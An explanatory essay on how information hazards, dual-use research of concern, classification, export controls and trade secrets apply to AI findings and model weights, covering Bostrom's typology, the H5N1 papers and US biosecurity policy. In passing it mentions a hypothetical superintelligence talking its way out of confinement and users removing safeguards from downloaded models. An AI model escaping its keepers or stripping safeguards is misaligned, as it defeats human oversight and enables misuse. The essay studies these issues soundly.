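# Information hazards, dual-use research, classified information, export-controlled data and trade secrets in AI policy

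## Why does one AI finding attract five different labels?

Information hazard, dual-use research of concern, classified information, export-controlled technical data and trade secret are five terms for knowledge that somebody has a reason not to share. A philosopher defined the first, and biosecurity officials wrote the second into the conditions of research grants. The others belong to national security law, trade law and commercial law. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often treat all five as one idea, so when a speaker calls a piece of AI research "hazardous" or "dual-use", listeners cannot tell whether the speaker means that it could hurt people or that the law restricts it. Most of the disputes have arisen in the United States, under US law.

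Suppose a company works out how to make an AI model much better at finding software flaws, the mistakes in a program that let an attacker break into a computer. The company writes up the method for its own staff but publishes nothing. Five different reasons could explain this, and outsiders can't see which ones apply.

### Five reasons for one silence

The company may fear what others would do with the method. A hospital's engineers could use it to find and repair flaws in their systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws first. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a survey of the ways knowledge can hurt people, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The survey leaves out harm from falsehoods, such as the damage that a false report that the method works might do.

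Or the researchers may have borrowed a habit from biology, where scientists review some experiments for possible misuse before they run them or publish the results. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield results that could be directly misused to cause significant harm. The definition comes from US government policy, most recently the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which placed certain federally funded work on dangerous pathogens and toxins under special oversight. Because the definition covers only the life sciences, a method for finding software flaws can be called DURC only by analogy. That analogy now rests on a withdrawn policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July 2026 and bars federal money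 for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, and for some life-sciences research abroad.

The company may also be silent because a government classified the finding, perhaps after the company produced it under contract for an intelligence agency. Classified information is information that a government has formally designated secret because disclosure could damage national security. The main US rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later order appears to have replaced. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A discovery that a company made with its own money and computers would ordinarily fall outside the order, however alarming it was. Information about nuclear weapons is the major exception, because a statute makes it secret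 from its creation, whoever produces it.

The company's lawyers may call the finding controlled technology, meaning technical information or software whose transfer abroad or to foreign persons may need a government licence. If the method falls under the controls, emailing it to an overseas office could need a licence. So could explaining it to a foreign engineer at the next desk, because US law can treat that conversation as an export to the engineer's country. Until the lawyers have worked out whether the controls apply, they will probably tell everyone to keep the method inside the building. The State Department's arms rules use the term "technical data", while the Commerce Department's rules for other goods use "technology". Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, sets out the two definitions side by side for its staff. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's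 export-control agency, gives the Commerce definition, which is very wide and includes the information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Most technology under that definition needs no special permission, and a separate control list identifies the part that may.

Finally, the company may call the finding a trade secret because it wants to stay ahead of its competitors. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, divides the federal definition into three parts: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret. A jury would therefore consider precautions such as passwords and confidentiality agreements, but would not need to consider whether the method could hurt anybody.

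Several of these reasons can apply at once. The arms-export definition of technical data that Berkeley Lab reproduces includes classified information about defence articles, so one document can be both classified and export-controlled. A company can also sincerely fear that criminals would use a finding and be glad that withholding it keeps it from rivals. Outsiders can't tell from the company's silence whether it is motivated by safety, commercial advantage or both.

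The term "dual-use" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In export control, it describes something with both civilian and military applications. In research ethics and biosecurity, it describes something that can be used for benefit or harm. The flaw-finding method is dual-use in both senses, since armies and civilian firms would want it, and so would defenders and thieves. This makes it easy to conclude, without noticing the step, that the method needs an export licence because people could misuse it. The U.S. Government anticipated this problem in its 2024 biology policy, stating that its use of "dual use" does not indicate which export regulations apply.

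### Describing a risk and attaching a status

Unlike the other four terms, "information hazard" describes a risk that anyone may assert, whether a company's safety team, a rival, a journalist or a government minister. The assertion may be right or wrong, and by itself it has no legal effect. Bostrom set out to catalogue harms from information and explicitly did not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought anyone would have to face those questions before taking a considered position on policy.

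Whether something is an information hazard also depends on whose harm the speaker has in mind. In Bostrom's example, a criminal risks having his whereabouts reported to the police. That is an information hazard to him, but nearly everyone else would welcome the report. Similarly, publishing the flaw-finding method could lead a foreign ministry to repair a flaw that a spy agency relies on to read the ministry's mail, which would harm the agency and benefit the ministry. Two people who agree on every fact about the method can therefore still disagree about whether publishing it is hazardous.

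The other four terms name statuses. Each status attaches when certain conditions hold, and each has its own decision-maker and its own consequences:

- For DURC, the research institution and the agency paying for the work made the assessment, and the main sanction was the loss of federal money. The 2026 policy still works through funding, and a researcher or institution that breaks it can lose eligibility for federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.
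- For classified information, a government official with written authority decides, and the people who hold the information must then protect it or face sanctions.
- For controlled technology, officials write the rules and the lists, the exporter has to work out whether its own technology is on them, and a transfer without a required licence breaks the law.
- For a trade secret no official decides anything in advance. The owner brings the status about by guarding the information, and a court rules on it if the owner sues someone for taking it.

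The status of a piece of information doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A soft drink recipe can be a trade secret even though publishing it would harm only the maker's profits. A hobbyist with no grant, no government contract and no wish for secrecy might post a new method of attack on a public website. That post could be extremely dangerous without counting as dual-use research, classified information, export-controlled data or a trade secret.

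Leaks also show the gap between a finding's legal status and its risk. Under Executive Order 13526, classified information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses it without permission, so a widely read document may still be classified. A trade secret loses its protection once competitors generally know the information, because it then fails the first step of the jury's test. The risk of harm depends instead on who has read the leaked method and what they can do with it.

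Information hazards are often the reason for creating statuses such as "classified" and "trade secret", which is partly why people treat the terms as synonyms. Bostrom's catalogue of these hazards includes "enemy hazard", the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains one's know-how. Much the same worries led governments to classify documents and legislatures to protect trade secrets.

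In 2026 the term "information hazard" entered a US government policy. Under the new life-sciences policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences". The government defined these as substantial negative effects "which could include an information hazard". It did not define the hazard further. A reviewer's opinion that a biology project would produce dangerous knowledge may now help decide whether the project can receive federal money, which complicates using "information hazard" as a purely descriptive term. The opinion has force there because officials wrote it into a test and named the people who apply the test, whereas the term still has no binding effect in a blog post about software flaws.

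### Findings, artefacts and the vocabulary of AI

The company in the example is holding back more than one thing, and some AI vocabulary is needed to say what.

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called the **model weights**. During **training**, computers run the model on huge numbers of examples and adjust the weights a little each time to bring its output closer to what the developer wants. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

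After its discovery, the company has both knowledge and files. The knowledge is a finding, which is a true or false statement that another laboratory could test or discover independently. It might be "training a model on this kind of data, in this order, doubles the share of flaws that it finds". The files are artefacts, such as the model's weights, the training code and the data. People can copy, run, steal or delete artefacts, but artefacts are not true or false.

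A finding and a model's weights spread in different ways. An engineer who resigns remembers the finding, however well the company secures its servers, but the weights stay behind unless somebody copies them. A rival who learns the finding still has to gather data and pay for a training run to get a comparable model, whereas a thief who gets the weights has the model's abilities at once and need not understand how the company produced them.

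Developers can also let people use an artefact in more than one way. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone may download. With **model access**, users send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but not the weights. This distinction already appears in government practice. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of model access before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

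Model access leaves the developer in control of **safeguards**, the measures that hinder misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, block them with a filter, or check who the customer is. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can often remove such measures and can always run the model without the developer's filters. Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, others may copy its abilities through **distillation**, which means training another model on its answers. A competitor that asked the flaw-finding model enough questions might be able to build a fairly good flaw-finder without seeing the weights or the method.

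Developers and governments run **capability evaluations** to learn what a model can do. They might give the model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. The score is a finding and the model is an artefact, and the two can have different statuses. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. Under such a process, a government could hold a classified score for a model that its developer sells to the public.

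How far each category extends depends on whether the item is a finding or an artefact. The 2024 definition of DURC covered both, since it included research that could provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies". Trade secret law is also broad, and the list in the U.S. Code includes methods and techniques alongside programs and codes. The Commerce Department's definition of "technology" covers information in any form, and its list of example forms includes "models". But the word appears between diagrams and formulae in a list of engineering documents, so it is weak evidence that the rule covers a file of AI weights.

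Bostrom's definition of an information hazard easily covers the company's finding. His examples also include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so raw data can qualify. Model weights are harder to classify because nobody can assert or deny a file of weights, and in that sense the file is not true information. Yet a person who runs it may get true answers about how to break into a hospital's computers.

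## What is an information hazard?

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought that people overlook many harms from knowledge because they presume that more knowledge is better. To provide a vocabulary for discussing those harms, he named and briefly defined more than thirty types in his survey, usually with an example. The examples range from nuclear weapons to a grandfather who gives away the result of a football match.

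### The definition and its limits

The definition covers the potential spread of information as well as its actual spread. A company's secret method for finding software flaws is therefore already an information hazard, because an employee could leak it. The information may cause harm directly, as when a spoiler ruins a film, or through someone who uses it, such as a burglar who learns when a house will be empty.

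Bostrom set falsehoods aside because many of the ways they hurt people are obvious. He also excluded commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country, because the harm comes from the order and not from anything the listeners learn.

An information hazard is a risk, and the harm may never happen. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, explained in 2020 that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, so that outcome doesn't show that people who worried about the paper misused the term.

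Bostrom was less clear about whose harm counts. He wrote that nobody should class it as a risk if information helps someone to do harm rightly, but then allowed that the wanted criminal faces a hazard from his own point of view. The term carries a moral judgement if it excludes rightful harms, but means only that somebody stands to lose if it includes the criminal's loss. People who use the term in policy debates rarely say which they mean, though the difference matters a good deal when the loser is a company or a spy agency.

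### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information is transferred and, separately, by the harm it does. Of his six modes of transfer, data, ideas and attention matter most for research.

A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The company's training code and exact recipe of training examples would fall in this category. Such details are the easiest kind of information to guard because people seldom memorize them in full.

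An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's examples are using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. A suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, because others then know that the attempt is worth making. Suppose the company announces that its model finds twice as many flaws as any other but publishes nothing about how. Every competitor now knows that a large improvement is possible and can budget for the search.

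An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws notice to information that is already public. An adversary has to search through a huge number of ways to do harm, so anyone who points to the most potent ones shortens the search. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. In a reply to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a forum essay, one commenter claims without a source that al-Qaeda began to explore bioterrorism after learning that the United States was worried about it. If attention hazards are real, "it's already on the internet" is a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. Criminals could learn where to start from a published test showing that AI models are most helpful with one kind of attack, even if every step of that attack is in old textbooks.

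Attention hazards also explain why suppression can backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

The remaining modes have less to do with technical findings. A template hazard arises when people or firms copy an example, such as a bad role model or a competitor's organisational structure. A signalling hazard arises when communicating reveals something about the sender. For example, able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, leaving it unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from how something is told, since a vivid account can set off reactions that a dry one would not.

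### Military and commercial secrets inside the typology

Bostrom's list of information hazards, sorted by their effects, covers the concerns behind both military and commercial secrecy. Military secrecy guards against what he called enemy hazard, the risk that an adversary gains strength from information. He added that a country can create this hazard by its own research. If its laboratories design a weapon and spies obtain the plans, its soldiers could face that weapon in the next war. He suggested that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because Americans depend on electronics more than their adversaries do.

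A country far ahead of its rivals in weapons technology could even be worse off if it speeds up its research. If secrets leak faster as the lead grows, each new generation of weapons may speed up development on both sides without lengthening the lead. Enemy hazard can therefore be a reason to do less research, whereas classification only limits who sees the results.

Commercial secrecy falls under competitiveness hazard, the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something. The competitor need not be malicious. In Bostrom's example, a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more. Intellectual property hazard is the special case in which one firm obtains another's know-how. Firms respond with confidentiality agreements, locked doors and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Trade secret protection depends on whether the owner took reasonable precautions, but the intellectual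 property hazard exists either way and is probably larger for a careless firm.

Under Bostrom's definition, a company that hides its flaw-finding method purely to stay ahead of competitors can truthfully call the method an information hazard, because disclosure would harm the company. A listener who knows the term from biosecurity will think the company is making a claim about public safety, and the definition does not require the company to correct that impression.

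Some readers have objected that the word "secret" already covers most of this. *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept*, another forum essay, classifies 12 of 33 types it considers as unambiguously adversarial and identifies nine more in which people's interests conflict or may conflict. Most of the rest depend on people reasoning imperfectly. The tally somewhat overstates the role of conflict because it omits development hazard, which Bostrom defined without reference to any particular rivalry.

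The essay supports its case with the standard result that an ideally rational person cannot expect to lose by learning a fact. Suppose a hospital administrator thinks it equally likely that a server has a dangerous flaw or has none. Taking the server offline causes a loss of 4 units, leaving a flawed server running causes a loss of 10, and leaving a sound one running causes no loss. Without further information, the administrator should take the server offline and accept the loss of 4, because leaving it running causes an average loss of 5. With a free and reliable test, the administrator takes the server offline only if it is flawed, and the average loss falls to 2. At worst, the administrator could ignore the test and still lose only 4.

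The result concerns averages, so a true fact can still mislead someone in a particular case. There is also a partial exception when people must coordinate without talking. Two friends who know of only one café will meet there, but they may miss each other after learning of a second that is equally good. Still, the result suggests that when information harms a rational person, it is usually because somebody else has it. Withholding information from people for their own good therefore needs more justification than withholding it from someone who could use it to harm others.

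In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed keeping the short form "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, such as a spoiler. The DNA sequence of smallpox would not qualify, because the danger comes from many people having it, not from its effect on a reader's mind. Yudkowsky worried that the word's "strange and mystical connotations" would attach to ordinary dangerous knowledge. One reply defended Bostrom's broader sense because people in biodefence use it in their work. Both senses are still used, and AI policy almost always needs the broader one.

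### Development hazard and ordinary AI progress

Bostrom's list includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", his term for threats that come from the cognitive sophistication of a program itself, not for the risks of AI research. One example is a superintelligent system that can only exchange text with its keepers and talks its way out of confinement. The program's actions cause the harm, whether or not anyone learns a dangerous fact. Bostrom seems to have been unsure how to classify this hazard. His table places it under hazards of information systems, but his text says not to count it there except in special cases, such as a computer virus that infects an AI.

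He then included AI under another category, **development hazard**, which is the risk that progress in a field of knowledge will produce new technological, organisational or economic capabilities with bad consequences. His main example was the work in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, which many of the researchers did for the joy of discovery. He expected AI developers to draw in the same way on neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics.

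A finding can be a development hazard even if nobody intends harm and it contains no instructions for doing anything. Suppose a university group shows how to train AI models with half the computing power. No criminal could do much with the paper on its own, but it fits the definition because it would make every later model cheaper to build, including any dangerous ones. Most successful AI research could fit for the same reason. Bostrom recognized how broad the category is, and included medical advances that reduce infant mortality because they might add to overpopulation. He also warned that risk does not make a development bad on balance, or mean that people shouldn't pursue it vigorously.

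The line between development hazard and enemy hazard is vague, as Bostrom admitted, but it affects the choice of remedy. If officials fear that one rival state will benefit from the training paper, they are worried about an enemy hazard, and keeping the paper from that state might help. Keeping it from one country does little if they are worried about accidents or about abuse by anyone.

### What Bostrom thought should follow

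Bostrom wrote that the best response to information hazards is often to do nothing. Even after accounting for the harms, society may still invest too little in finding and sharing information, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. When a response is needed, there are alternatives to secrecy. People can put less effort into finding certain things out, choose a safer format or context for sharing information, or add the missing facts when a partial account would mislead.

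Bostrom was also suspicious of those who ask for restrictions, noting that such policies have often served special interests. He quoted *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay by the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), which argued that people who "get ahead" in secret organisations owe much of their power to what they alone may read, so they naturally see publication as a danger. Bostrom's quotation begins just after Kantrowitz concedes that researchers, himself included, are strongly biased towards openness.

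Kantrowitz argued more broadly that openness makes a country stronger in a long peacetime rivalry. Anyone can attack a mistake in open science, but mistakes that powerful people cherish survive in a secret project, because outside critics can't see them and insiders settle disputes by political strength. In cryptography, for example, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had objected that open research by a few mathematicians would show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if secret programmes abroad would miss what those mathematicians could find, the American one might miss it too. He still accepted secrecy for submarine positions, and thought that a new organisation could use it well for a short time in a crisis.

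The evidence for this is thin. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* notes that Kantrowitz gave few examples and fewer sources, and that private companies develop products in secret without failing in the way he predicted. The commenter who mentioned al-Qaeda adds that the NSA and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obvious decline, and that early nuclear scientists' restraint about publishing plausibly helped the Manhattan Project gain its lead. These points weaken the claim that openness wins arms races. They do less to weaken the claim Bostrom needed, which is that insiders gain from secrecy, so outsiders should discount insiders' assurances.

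Bostrom ended without choosing a policy. One response to his catalogue of information hazards would be to give up the blanket commitment to truth-seeking and ask which areas of knowledge deserve support. Outsiders would then join the decisions, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. Another would be to defend free inquiry and accept the losses. He noted that perhaps the strongest argument for an uncompromising defence is itself about an information hazard, because norms of honest reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions could wreck them.

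### Can the definition say what to withhold?

The definition sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be, so it covers nearly any true statement. It covers both the company's method for finding flaws and a bulletin urging hospitals to install a security patch, since attackers read bulletins and could target hospitals that are slow to install it. Withholding everything that fits the definition would mean withholding the bulletin too. A reader of Convergence Analysis's explainer wondered whether all basic research would count, which would make the concept "rather vacuous".

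The explainer advises against applying the label to all of biology. It suggests "potential information hazard" for cases in which nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but the possibility seems worth bearing in mind. This term helps with remote worries, but it doesn't distinguish the method from the bulletin, because the reason for concern is specific in both.

Bostrom meant the definition as vocabulary, not as a rule. *Information hazards are risks of harm, not necessarily net harm*, a follow-up comment by the explainer's author, argues that a person can call something an information hazard and still think it worth sharing. The comment acknowledges that Bostrom's paper doesn't state this outright and that others may use the term differently. It also stresses that the audience matters. Hospital engineers and a criminal gang would use the flaw-finding method differently, so the company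 could give it to the engineers first and try to keep it from the gang.

Bostrom's term can be defended on the grounds that an information hazard may still be worth publishing. But then "we withheld it because it is an information hazard" is an incomplete reason. Anyone who gives it still has to say how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it, and what the public loses by not knowing.

Those losses can be considerable in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information hazards among the reasons researchers struggle to measure how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Many researchers test harmless stand-ins instead, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria, and the size of the real risk remains very uncertain. The report describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", whereas Bostrom used the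 term for a risk, which changes with the audience and the circumstances. Calling the information itself the hazard makes it easier to treat danger as a fixed property of a document.

Bostrom's general definition has a different weakness when applied to model weights and software: it covers the spread of true information, and they are neither true nor false. A pathogen's genetic sequence is at least correct or incorrect about a real organism. One could say that a file of weights truly records the model's weights, but by that standard every file is true information about itself, and the limit to truth excludes very little. Bostrom's typology includes "information infrastructure misuse hazard", for a system that works as designed and serves a harmful purpose. An AI model that helps a burglar fits this entry fairly well, but the danger comes from having a working tool rather than from the spread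 of true information. His later policy paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Turning this vocabulary into a rule requires a threshold and a named person to apply it. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "information hazard of concern" for a narrower class. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for judging infohazard claims and a four-level disclosure scale for safety research. The scale treats commercial confidentiality as a separate constraint on openness, whereas Bostrom's typology counts both information that a company fears its rivals could use and information about a lethal virus as information hazards.

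## What makes research dual-use research of concern?

US officials created the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to identify the small part of biology that deserves close review before it is carried out, and they made universities and funding agencies responsible for that review. Unlike Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, DURC had a threshold and specified who would apply it. Officials have since replaced the category, but people who write about AI still use the name.

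### Two meanings of "dual-use"

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares the civil-military and misuse senses of "dual-use". In the civil-military sense, an exporter has to ask who could use an item. A navigation chip that guides both tractors and missiles is dual-use even if every army that buys it behaves lawfully. In the misuse sense, a biologist has to judge what harm people could do with a result. A study of how a wheat disease spreads is dual-use if someone could use it to ruin harvests, whether or not any army is interested. The two senses overlap a little, because the US export definition includes terrorist uses as well as military ones.

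The misuse sense is too broad to be the only basis for regulation, since it is hard to think of a branch of biology it excludes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which everyone needs and which account for at least half of knife crimes. They argue that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for those crimes, and suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

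### What "of concern" adds

The 2024 definition of DURC narrowed the misuse sense of "dual-use" with three conditions. First, reviewers had to be able to reasonably anticipate the dangerous result. The U.S. Government explained that experts in the subject should expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident, but a result that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. Second, someone had to be able to misapply the result with at most minor modification, so a discovery that would take a hostile laboratory ten years to turn into a weapon would presumably not qualify. Third, the threat had to be significant, with potential consequences for public health, crops, animals, the environment, military equipment or national security.

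The company's method for finding software flaws fails these conditions only because it isn't life-sciences research. Its inventors know what it does, a criminal could use it as it stands, and using it to attack hospitals would endanger public health.

Cases within biology can be harder to judge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes an Australian team that was looking for a way to control mouse populations and reported in 2001 that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that a similar change could let smallpox escape its vaccine. Another group at the same institution thought the result was foreseeable and concluded that nobody should have attempted the work. It is unclear whether the result was directly usable, because a misuser would first have had to obtain smallpox, which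 no longer circulates, and then make the change work there, which is arguably more than a minor modification. The consequences of misuse could have been catastrophic. Two competent reviewers could apply the same conditions to this case and disagree. Experts did disagree about publication, which some thought dangerous and others thought useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

### The bird flu papers

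The category grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, usually called the Fink report. It identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern". The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can advise officials but cannot stop an experiment or a publication. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the board adopted the report's definition in 2007.

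The board's most famous case concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom passes from person to person but often kills the people it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that his team had made the virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The board considered the papers only after both teams had finished their experiments and submitted the papers to journals.

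In December 2011 the board recommended against publishing details in the papers that could help someone repeat the work, though it was willing to have the general conclusions published. Critics feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain. Defenders replied that the people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for. The mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not all in the same strain.

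The board changed its mind at the end of March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members did not find the work harmless, but they judged that the new versions would not immediately enable misuse. This reasoning was close to the "no, or only minor, modification" condition, which concerns how far a reader would still be from doing harm.

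Dutch officials held that Fouchier still needed an export licence, because sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under European dual-use rules. He applied under protest, and they granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether he had. The research was dual-use in both senses, but the American board, which was set up to consider misuse, could only advise, while Dutch trade officials could have used export law to block the paper.

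Lewis and colleagues think the arguments over publication are largely unresolved. They warn that a late public dispute about suppressing a paper draws attention to it. They also cite a source for the story about al-Qaeda and bioterrorism, which the forum commenter told without citing one.

Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. As a result, few laboratories could try to develop an antitoxin. When other researchers obtained samples of the bacterium that produces the toxin, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

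### Lists, committees and grant conditions

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), released the same week as the board's reversal, required regular review of government-funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Research Professional News' *Dual use research policy focuses on 15 agents and toxins* (2013) reported a version of a companion policy for universities and other institutions, which paired the same 15 agents with seven categories of study. The final policy, announced in the Federal Register (2014) that September, gave institutions a year to prepare.

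With a list-based system, a scientist can usually find out quickly whether a project needs review, but dangerous work on an unlisted organism escapes review. Lewis and colleagues thought such work was easy to imagine, and doubted that anyone could define exactly which biology is risky. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), the advisory board acknowledged in 2023 that the existing policies captured only a small fraction of the relevant research.

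The U.S. Government responded in 2024 by lengthening its lists of agents and experimental outcomes. The first list included every pathogen and toxin under the federal Select Agent rules, which regulate who may possess the most dangerous ones. The second included nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A project that fell on both lists counted as DURC only if it also met the definition. Research that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen went to a second, higher level of review.

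The lead scientist first checked the proposal against the lists. A committee of at least five people, usually at the scientist's institution, then decided whether the project was DURC, weighed its risks against its benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments could not start until the funding agency approved the plan.

The plan could cover how the scientists would communicate their results, but secrecy was not the normal outcome. The government expected committee members to understand that the DURC label did not necessarily mean scientists should abandon the research or keep it secret. If a committee saw no safe option except stopping the work or withholding the results, the policy suggested asking the funding agency for advice.

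These requirements bound institutions because they took federal money, while privately funded companies were only encouraged to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover private research unless it involves select agents.

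### What is in force in late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 policy and the oversight described in earlier policies.

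The new US government policy no longer uses lists of agents. Reviewers now start from seven outcomes, then ask whether the research could have significant negative consequences for society. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink report.

The definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" differs from the old definition of DURC, which depended on somebody misapplying a result. The new definition covers research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, so an accidental leak can count as well as an attack, and it drops the condition about minor modification. The U.S. Government also now refuses to fund such research at all, whereas a DURC project could go ahead under an approved plan. Scientists with a borderline project must go through a national review body, with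 a plan to ensure that the work never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy binds scientists who receive or apply for federal life-sciences money, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that pay it. Federally funded institutions must also report any privately funded dangerous or borderline projects each year. Agencies must write into their grants that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by false statements. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation.

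Publication remains mostly open. Journals "should consider" special review for borderline papers, and according to an official U.S. government summary, the policy is not meant to impede publishing. However, institutions must avoid public releases that compromise national security, which is broad enough that it could lead cautious university lawyers to hold back many releases.

Much of the system is not yet running. The policy gives agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance in one passage and until mid-January 2027 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, uses the earlier date and keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page, still stated the pause in early September. Without lists, much also depends on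 how reviewers interpret the seven outcomes. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies agree on defined, objective criteria.

### Does AI research qualify?

Training a general language model is not life-sciences research, so neither policy covers it. Training a model to design proteins or genomes comes closer to life-sciences research, because the government counts bioinformatics among the life sciences. In 2024 the U.S. Government encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review computational work that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a dangerous pathogen or a novel biological agent or toxin.

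The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design novel biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. If a proposal includes making the designed agent, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to AI's risks without calling for a ban on using AI in hazardous biology. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments.

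The best-known early warning about such models came from chemistry. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software their company used to look for medicines. The software normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic, but for the experiment they made it seek them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The team made none of the molecules, and the article did not list the new ones. The toxicity scores were predictions, and anyone wanting a weapon would still have had to work out how to make the substance.

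The experiment does not fit the DURC conditions neatly. The researchers wrote that they had not previously considered the possibility of misuse, which is a problem for any review that depends on scientists anticipating it. The experiment also involved no pathogen or biological toxin, so the US lists would not have covered it. Biological design has since advanced. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast, describes an experiment in which trained AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The 2026 policy does not cover the design step in such work.

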